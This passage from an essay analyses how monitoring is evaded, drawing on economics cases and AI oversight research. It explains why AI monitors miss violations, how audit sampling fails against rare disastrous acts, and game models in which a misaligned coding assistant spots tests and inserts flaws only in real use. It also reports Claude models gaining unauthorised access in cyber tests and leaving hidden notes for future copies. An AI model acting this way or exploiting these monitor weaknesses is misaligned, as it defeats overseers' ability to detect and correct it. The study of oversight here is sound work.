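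A monitor needs more information to get past that ceiling. One way to get it is to rerun the same request after changing the other customers' data. A leaked value can change between runs, but a clean reply stays the same. Xu tested monitors on leaks that all looked ordinary, giving them different amounts of information, with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values.

| What the monitor had | Average score without a rule | Average score with a rule |
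|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| One transcript and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the second run and compare its prediction with the reply. This was useless, because the models mostly repeated the value they had just read. Their predictions matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, whereas picking one of the four possible values at random would have matched 25% of the time.

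The monitors here needed both information and instructions. Those given the customer's true record but no rule still made many mistakes, and one scored 49%. A developer whose monitor misses violations can therefore test it again with the missing record and an explicit rule. If the score rises sharply, the main problem was the missing information and instructions rather than the monitor's capability.

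When Xu let the monitors answer that they could not verify a reply, they did so in only 12.6% of the cases where nobody could have verified it. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks. Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies, but it would have looked like an excellent monitor to anyone who counted only the leaks it caught.

### How far better instructions can go

Someone has to know what a violation looks like before they can write an instruction to look for it. When Xu's monitors were told to compare the value the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in details that the reply mentioned in passing. Telling them to look for any difference raised the 1.4% to 90.4%, but they then also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. Similarly, when Ecuador's tax authority matched firms' revenue against other records, the firms exaggerated their costs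 instead.

Xu's leaks came from a simulated fault, and no model was trying to hide them. A capable model trying to get data past a narrow monitor could put it in the part of the reply that the monitor doesn't check. So the study shows that a monitor can fail for reasons other than weakness, but not that weakness wouldn't matter against an adversary. Engels and colleagues tested adversaries and found that monitors improved with general ability in most of their games. The two results are compatible if instructions help when someone has already worked out what the monitor should look for, and general ability helps when the monitor has to work that out itself.

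Instructions that help a monitor catch one kind of violation also don't reliably help it catch another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A second run and a rule brought the average to 83.9%, but GPT-4o mini, which had scored above 90% on data leaks, stayed at 50%. GPT-4o scored 99% without the rule but only 89% with it.

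A mistake in Xu's work shows that a second AI opinion may add little. Two leading models reviewed an early version of the test and certified that all 40 of its scenarios were impossible to judge from one transcript. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 scenarios where such a comparison made sense, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the transcript. A simple count exposed the error, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

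### How many random checks a weak monitor needs

Even a good monitor can't check everything if work arrives faster than it can be reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It finds that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has risen while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. It also cites randomized experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. The capability gap can therefore widen both because models improve and because the people checking them lose practice.

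Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly pick a piece of research work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to cram. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until someone can.

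Such an audit is easier than finding a hidden flaw, because the auditor only has to judge whether a person understands the work. But a team can understand a program well and still miss a backdoor in it.

Auditors can often find a fault with only a few checks. If a share f of the work is faulty and auditors choose items at random, the chance that n checks find at least one fault is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 25%, 17 checks find at least one with 99% probability. This holds for a thousand items or a million, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the amount of AI-written code.

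Bodkin and colleagues assume in their calculation that a check always recognises a fault. If a check recognises one only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ. The table keeps f at 25%.

| Recognition rate d | Chance that 17 checks find a fault | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 17 |
| 50% | 90% | 35 |
| 20% | 58% | 90 |
| 4% | 16% | 459 |

A weak monitor can therefore make up for a low d with more checks, and AI monitors are cheap enough to run that they can make many. But the table assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. If all the faulty items share one flaw, and there is a one-in-five chance that the monitor can recognise it, then 17 checks succeed about 20% of the time, and a million checks would do no better. This case is more worrying for AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake and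 thousands of copies of one monitor may all miss it.

False alarms cause another problem. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound items, 17 checks of entirely sound work will produce at least one alarm 58% of the time. The same number of checks is equally likely to find a real fault when a quarter of the work is faulty and d is 20%. An alarm is therefore of little use unless someone more capable than the monitor can investigate it.

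### A single disastrous act

Random checks work against a widespread fault because any one example reveals it, but a single disastrous act leaves only one example to find. If a model sabotages one task out of 10,000, a random sample of 17 has a 0.17% chance of including that task. For a 99% chance of catching it, the monitor would have to check 9,900 tasks and detect sabotage without fail. If the monitor has only a 20% chance of detecting sabotage in a task it checks, checking all 10,000 tasks still gives only a 20% chance of catching it.

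The check would also have to come before the act takes effect. A developer who finds a widespread fault after a month can still fix the rest of the work, but it may be too late to act once a model has copied itself to an outside server. If each attempt is independent, a monitor that stops 99% of such attempts has about an even chance of missing at least one in 69.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how hard it is to find rare acts afterwards. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan left out a set of transcripts in which Claude turned out to have internet access too. Anthropic noticed these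 only in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident were a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had a less than 1% chance of including any of them.

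Anthropic could run the wider search because it already knew what to look for. The first scan missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the relevant transcripts, so a more capable monitor would not have helped. However, the wider search can't rule out incidents that left no sign of internet access or that Claude failed to recognise.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If monitoring is unreliable, a developer can still argue that its models are not yet capable of doing much harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this argument. Its first main claim about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also argues that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from a misaligned model. It acknowledges that covert capabilities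 and evaluation awareness may be greater than Anthropic believes.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. While a classifier isn't running, dangerous requests go unflagged even if no one tries to outwit it.

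In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

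The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the risk report, because METR had begun it before some of its staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's argument, and METR did not measure how often the company's monitors miss something.

An argument from limited capabilities becomes weaker as models improve. It also depends on tests of what the models can do, and a model that recognised a test could deliberately underperform. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of models at the time, and suggested that Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring. A year later, the same argument had to support a similar conclusion about much more capable models.

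The margin shows signs of shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR, which this time had extensive access to private data, found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

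Outsiders have little basis for judging for themselves. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can check their reasoning. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

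## What carries over from people and firms to AI

METR's reviewers had no measurement of how often Anthropic's monitors miss something. Most of the research on people and firms included a second measurement of the behaviour, which makes it possible to compare how each kind of evasion worked. The last row of the table adds the safety tests that AI developers run.

| Case | What was predictable | What the monitor could recognise | How the monitored party learned | Where the violation moved | Who controlled the monitor | What exposed the evasion |
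|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish sellers in Chile | Day and time, in about half of the inspected circuits | Hake on open display | By watching inspectors, and probably from other sellers | Into coolers and "frozen" stock | National agency | Mystery shoppers |
| Drunk drivers in Rajasthan | Road and weekday, where checkpoints were fixed | Drunk drivers who passed | By meeting checkpoints | Probably to other roads | Police | Accident reports |
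| Air pollution in US counties | Sampling dates | Nearly all pollution at the site, while running | From the calendar and recent readings | To days without sampling | State and local agencies | Satellites |
| Volkswagen | The entire test | Exhaust in the laboratory, but not the software | From the published procedure | To the road | Regulators, who relied on VW to disclose the software | Portable analysers |
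| Firms in Ecuador | The revenue figure to match | Understated revenue, but not exaggerated costs | From the notices | From revenue to costs | Tax authority | Costs that rose with revenue |
| Wealthy Americans | Auditors' lack of foreign bank records | At most 4 to 10% of hidden accounts | Not studied | To foreign banks and private businesses | Tax authority | Confessions and bank records |
| German banks | The formula for capital requirements | Very little, because defaults are rare and cluster | By building the models | To new loans with understated risk | Banks, with supervisors' approval | Actual defaults, and estimates that did not affect capital |
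| Factories in Gujarat | Audit dates | Most violations, though auditors reported about a third | Not studied | Nowhere, because auditors wrote down false readings | Factories, which paid the auditors | Surprise re-checks |
| AI models in safety tests | Often, that the task was a test | An unknown share of misbehaviour | Through training | Unclear, since some models behaved worse in tests | Mostly the developer | Experiments on the models' internal activity and comparisons with real use, with mixed results |

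### When monitoring failed and when it held

The deterrence condition, q·d·F ≥ v, assumes that a violator finds out about a check only afterwards. In several of these cases he could see it coming. Let *a* be the share of checks that he recognises early enough to behave well during them. Suppose also that behaving well for that long costs him nothing, and that ordinary business never looks like a check. He then violates only when he sees no sign of a check. The chance that one is under way after all is q(1 − a)/(1 − qa), so monitoring deters him if

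[q(1 − a)/(1 − qa)] · d · F ≥ v.

The table shows what share of checks he must recognise before monitoring stops deterring him, using the gain of 1 and penalty of 10 from the earlier examples.

| Check rate q | If the monitor recognises 90% of violations | If it recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | Monitoring never deters him |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

Frequent checks can therefore deter even someone who spots most of them, because a moment that looks safe is still fairly likely to be a check. Infrequent checks deter only if they are hard to spot. If we count every trip in a Volkswagen as a separate act, only a tiny share of acts were checked, and the software recognised nearly every test, so no fine for failing the test could have deterred the company. American counties knew the sampling days just as reliably, but behaving well for a day was expensive for them, and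 the formula leaves out that cost.

Monitoring also failed for reasons unrelated to whether people could foresee a check. American tax auditors lacked foreign bank records, Gujarat's auditors did not report honestly, and the authorities in Udaipur and Pakistan did not follow up on what the checks had found. More checks would not have fixed these problems.

Monitoring worked better where someone fixed the specific weakness that violators were exploiting. In the trial by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, unpredictable visits cut illegal sales more than predictable ones. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents in Rajasthan, while fixed ones hardly did. In Denmark, taxpayers had almost no room to cheat on income that employers and banks reported. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

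China's air monitors belong on both lists. Axbard and Deng's *Informed Enforcement* finds that real-time monitors led local officials to enforce existing rules more strictly against firms and to target the right firms better, and that total pollution fell. Officials with performance incentives drove these effects. In the satellite study of automated monitors, however, the clean-up was concentrated near the instruments, especially where leaders had good chances of promotion. The same ambition seems to have produced both real enforcement and cosmetic cleaning.

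It is hard to find a case in the table where the monitored party's only advantage was skill. Wealthy taxpayers and German banks come closest, but their monitors mainly lacked information. The evidence is much stronger on predictability and independence than on what happens when the monitored party is simply more capable.

### Evasion that nobody measured

Every row has an entry in the last column, because otherwise nobody would have known about the evasion. The cases are therefore not a representative sample of monitoring. Researchers tend to look where they already suspect something, which makes failure appear too common. The table also leaves out any evasion that no shopper, satellite or leaked customer list revealed, and this biases it in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which error is larger, so counting the failures in the table would not give the probability that AI monitoring will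 fail.

A monitor that looks only where it expects violations creates the same problem in its own records. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models a changing environment in which the monitor gets data only from its own checks. If it chooses each check only for the immediate result, its past data are worthless. If it also checks in order to learn, it stays vigilant and violations fall. Checking to learn partly solves the problem in the basic inspection game, where a monitor that catches nobody has no reason to continue.

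Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to build such learning into AI oversight. An auditor model flags suspicious answers, and a more reliable judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random selection is hidden from both the auditor and the model that wrote the answers.

Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 60 of them wrong. The judge also reviews 90 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds nine wrong. Since the judge reviewed one in ten of the unflagged answers, each of those nine errors counts as ten, and the estimate is 60 + 90 = 150 wrong answers, or 15%. Counting only the flagged errors would give 6%, and dividing all 69 errors by the 190 reviewed answers would give 36%. The 15% estimate still counts only errors that the judge can recognise.

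### How a model differs from a taxpayer

Fines deter people largely because people anticipate them. A driver who has never been stopped at a checkpoint may stay sober because he expects one. Training by reward mostly changes behaviour that the model has shown and the developer has rated. If a monitor catches one violation in 1,000, the developer does not correct the other 999 and may even reward them, however severely it punishes the one. Becker's cheapest policy, catching very few offenders and punishing those few very severely, would therefore work poorly in training unless the model's reasoning took the punishment into account.

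Training, unlike a fine, can also change what an AI is trying to achieve (its utility function). AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that a developer can make this change in response to what the AI has done. Most economic models don't allow for this. A fined taxpayer still gains v from cheating, so the threat has to outweigh that gain every year. Successful training would lower v itself, and the model would behave well even with no monitor. Unsuccessful training might leave v unchanged and teach the model to hide, which lowers d. We can't predict from the deterrence condition which of these will happen. A model that knows it is in training may also try to avoid being changed, a motive with no close equivalent among taxpayers.

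Training a model to do one thing can also unexpectedly change how it behaves in unrelated situations. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a language model that researchers had trained to put security flaws into code. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. The paper cites experiments in which models made choices similar to those economic theory predicts for a rational person, but also work that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences. Both kinds of evidence come from older models.

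Copies of a model differ from a population of people because they share what training has taught them. Each seller in Chile had to learn about inspectors by watching them or hearing from someone nearby, whereas an update to a model changes every copy at once, for better or worse. Das and colleagues show that an auditor gains nothing from adjusting its audit rates to the reports it receives, but their proof assumes many small claimants, none of whom can shift the overall pattern alone. That assumption fails if copies of a model all begin to misreport together, so adjusting audit rates might then be worthwhile.

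A model normally keeps no memory of one test when it takes the next, but this may change. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. An agent that could keep permanent notes would be more like a fish seller who remembers the last inspection.

The misbehaviour need not be strategic. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured it in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly everywhere except in those episodes. Volkswagen's software also behaved differently during tests, but nobody planned the organisms' behaviour. An older example is weeds that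 have evolved to look like crops because farmers pull out the ones that don't.

An organism that cannot anticipate a penalty won't respond to a threat, so estimates of how taxpayers react to fines don't apply to it. But selection can still favour whatever passes the check, if something in the surroundings distinguishes the check from everything else. The evidence on distinguishable tests therefore applies more widely than the evidence on penalties.

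### Advantages an inspector never had

Someone who monitors an AI system can run it again on the same input. If a model misbehaves on some task 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that it will do so at least once in 300 runs. The model won't remember the earlier runs, whereas a driver whom the police sent past the same checkpoint 300 times would notice. Xu used a related method, with second runs on different customer records. Rerunning works only if the input doesn't look like a test, which is why OpenAI replayed tasks from real work.

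The monitor can also examine the model's internal activity, whereas an auditor can only guess what a taxpayer intends. The methods for doing this are already noisy, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that a model could learn to make their results misleading, or that training could lead it to do so. They think this might be harder than deceiving an ordinary test.

Logs are a third advantage because a developer can keep them until it has a better monitor. If today's monitor detects 20% of violations and next year's detects 70%, the two together will find 76% if their mistakes are independent. Tax authorities can reopen old returns, but they can't recover a cash sale that left no record. A complete log of an AI agent's work includes steps that nobody thought suspicious at the time. The second reading comes too late to stop a disastrous act, and it can miss logs that nobody remembers to search,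 as Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access did.

### Inspection games with an AI player

Several recent models describe how an AI would behave if it responded strategically to tests. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it passes all of them, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant's goal is to insert security flaws once it is in use.

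If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws in 1% of tasks whether or not it was being tested, someone who initially thought the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned could put the probability that it was misaligned below 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 clean tests. But a strategic misaligned assistant that could recognise the tests would behave well in all of them, so clean results would not distinguish it from an aligned one.

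Now suppose the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, so it has to choose one rate of misbehaviour for both. It gains 1 from each flaw it inserts in real use and nothing from good work. Its best rate is about one flaw in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and means it inserts about ten flaws if the company deploys it. More tests would lead it to insert fewer flaws, but would not make the company more likely to catch it. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would lower its rate to about one in 10,000 and still pass 37% of the time, but it would insert only about one flaw if deployed.

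The 37% depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant gains nothing from good work. According to the formula, with 1,000 tests, an assistant that valued doing a task properly more than about a thousandth as much as inserting a flaw would never insert one, because it would lose too much by failing. An assistant that strongly disliked good work would misbehave often and almost certainly fail. Nobody knows which assumption fits a real model, so the 37% is not a forecast.

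Clues that appear only in real use are a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, and the tests contain no clues. The assistant's best strategy is to insert flaws only in those tasks. It passes every test and later inserts about 100 flaws, however many tests the developer adds. A developer therefore needs to know whether anything in real tasks, as well as in tests, lets the assistant tell the two apart.

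This version of the game comes from earlier research by three members of the same team. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) assumes that a developer can neither punish an AI nor restrict what it does. The paper shows that if the AI can't tell tests from real tasks, a developer who commits to a testing plan in advance can both expose a misaligned AI and make it behave better in real use. Tests can still expose a misaligned AI if the developer can't commit, or if the AI gets partial clues about which tasks are real. But without commitment, tests don't help if the AI can always tell them from real tasks. *Friend or Foe* (2025) instead studies how a designer can limit an AI's information and discretion, without trying to find out whether it is misaligned, so that even a hostile AI can do only a bounded amount of harm.

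Other models differ mostly in what they allow the monitor to do:

- In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI decides at each step whether to act alone or ask a person, who may then step in. The person cannot override it when it acts alone. The monitored party therefore controls its own check rate, so the model helps explain why an AI might defer but not how to catch one that doesn't.
- In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), a principal pays an AI agent for results and commits to inspecting at random. There is no best policy, because the principal can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more when it does inspect. For example, it could replace a certain payment of 1 with a 1% chance of 100. Taken to the extreme, the agent would almost never get paid, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse the job.

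These are all theoretical results about an AI that competently pursues a fixed goal. Agarwal and colleagues provide a rare test with real models. In one training run, they kept the rewards for the solver and auditor fixed. As the solver became more competent, the auditor had less to gain from checking, and at one point it declined to check 99.7% of the time. This matches the prediction that a monitor loses its reason to check when compliance improves. The result comes from a single run with small models, and training produced it without either model having to reason about the game.

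### AI companies that report on themselves

None of these complications arise for an AI company, so the findings on published schedules, self-reported risk and auditors chosen by their clients should apply to it much as they do to other firms. Software companies have also changed products after a test. According to Kovařík and colleagues, some HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them, because a change in a software update took effect only after several months.

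The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep monitoring how those systems behave in use. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that has to report on its system 12 times. Each report gives one number, such as a success rate. The auditor checks some of the reports and, in the simulation, knows the true figure. The auditor flags a report only if the error is larger than chance would normally explain. That threshold is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 cases and 10 points for a sample of 100. The table shows what happened when the company overstated its results by 5 points.

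| What the company did | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated every report | Checked four reports | Caught at the first audit |
| Overstated only the reports it knew were safe | Checked four random reports, after disclosing which ones | Never caught |
| Guessed which reports were safe and overstated those | Checked four random reports, kept secret | Caught in all 30 runs |
| Overstated every report and cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 | Checked four reports | Never caught |
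| Did the same | Checked four reports and required a sample of at least 500 | Caught at the first audit |

Drawing the audit dates by lottery achieved nothing once the company knew the result, because the checks were random but no longer unpredictable. Burnat and Davidson also tested a company that calculated five versions of the same measure and always reported the most flattering one. It overstated its results by about 4.5 points on average, and an auditor on a regular schedule usually caught it at the first or second audit.

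These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. A company that guesses four dates out of 12 has a 1 in 495 chance of getting them all right, which explains why the auditor caught it in every run. The simulated companies don't weigh gains against penalties or learn from being caught, and Burnat and Davidson did not fit the numbers to real firms. The benchmark still shows that secret dates and a minimum sample fix different weaknesses. The minimum would also flag a product that really has few users. In practice, the auditor might not know the true figure, because the law makes the provider responsible for collecting the data.

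Whether a regulator gains more from better auditors or from more of them depends on how good its current auditors are. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a fault 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is therefore 32% in one audit and 69% over three. Inspecting twice as many controls would raise the yearly chance to 64%, while perfect recognition would raise it only to 40%. If the auditor recognised a fault only 10% of the time, the yearly chance would be 4%. Twice as many inspections would then raise it to 8%, and perfect recognition would raise it to 40%. The book's conclusion that better recognition or targeting helps more than additional auditors thus fits a weak auditor better than the one in its example.

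*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn how close they can get to a legal limit. Clear, machine-readable rules led more firms to operate just inside the limit, and harm to consumers rose. The most effective remedy combined randomised audits with a separate check on actual harm. Removing the harm check undid nearly all of the improvement, while removing the randomisation made little difference. The firms' options and payoffs were invented, so the simulation is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the satellite and road-test evidence on the value of measuring outcomes.

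### Violations that come back in a new form

After a regulator catches a firm in a harmful practice, the firm may change the practice just enough that the regulator has to discover it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a game. A regulator chooses how good its detection technology will be, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects the harmful practice and sanctions the firm, the firm decides whether to pay for a redesign. When sanctions are limited, the firm either never starts, stops once the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning.

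A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose a harmful practice earns the firm 1 a month, the fine is 4 and a redesign costs 6. If the regulator has a 12% chance of recognising the practice each month, each version lasts about eight months and earns about 8. That is more than the fine, so the firm starts, but less than the 10 that the fine and a redesign cost together, so it stops when caught. With these numbers, the firm never starts if the monthly chance is above 25%, and keeps redesigning if it is below 10%. If AI tools cut the cost of a redesign to 1, the threshold for redesigning rises to 20%.

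| Monthly chance of recognition | Redesign costs 6 | Redesign costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 months of harm, 4 cases | 100 months of harm, 4 cases |
| 8% | 100 months of harm, 8 cases | 100 months of harm, 8 cases |
| 12% | About 8 months of harm, 1 case | 100 months of harm, 12 cases |
| 30% | No harm | No harm |

The figures are averages over 100 months. Going from 4% to 8% doubles the regulator's workload and prevents nothing, although an agency that judged itself by its case count would think it was doing twice as well. In their full model, Jin and colleagues also find that, below a threshold, more investment in AI monitoring can add work without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesigns cheaper.

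The size of the fine also matters. In the simplified version without any fine, the firm always starts the practice, because it keeps whatever it earns before the regulator recognises it. Voluntary evaluations of AI companies are similar, unless a bad report drives away customers or leads a government to act.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article that makes the same argument about thresholds, adds that the result depends on how quickly an agency learns to recognise new patterns. It predicts the same problem in phishing, robocalls and investment scams. Something similar could happen if a developer trains a model not to show a behaviour and it starts showing a variant that the monitor misses. The developer's own training would then be doing the work of redesigning the behaviour, and the monitor could keep finding new cases while the underlying problem remained.

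Jin and colleagues also consider what happens when people have to review what an AI monitor flags. False alarms then matter as much as missed violations. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 activities a month, of which 50 are violations, and the regulator's staff can review 100 of the monitor's flags, chosen at random.

| Violations flagged | Harmless activities flagged | Total flags | Violations that staff reach |
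|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 239 | 17 |
| 90% | 4% | 443 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 90 | 40 |

Staff reach fewer violations with the more sensitive monitor in the second row than with the one in the first. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% more than doubles the number they reach, although the monitor is no better at detecting violations.

False alarms also harm the innocent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds that when this harm is counted, more auditing makes society better off only up to a point. A private firm that doesn't bear the harm prefers the heaviest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible. A planner who counts the harm would audit more and punish less, and if the gain from cheating grew, would improve detection and leave the penalty unchanged. An AI company that polices its own customers could also be tempted to punish heavily and detect little,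 since closing an account costs it less than investigating properly.
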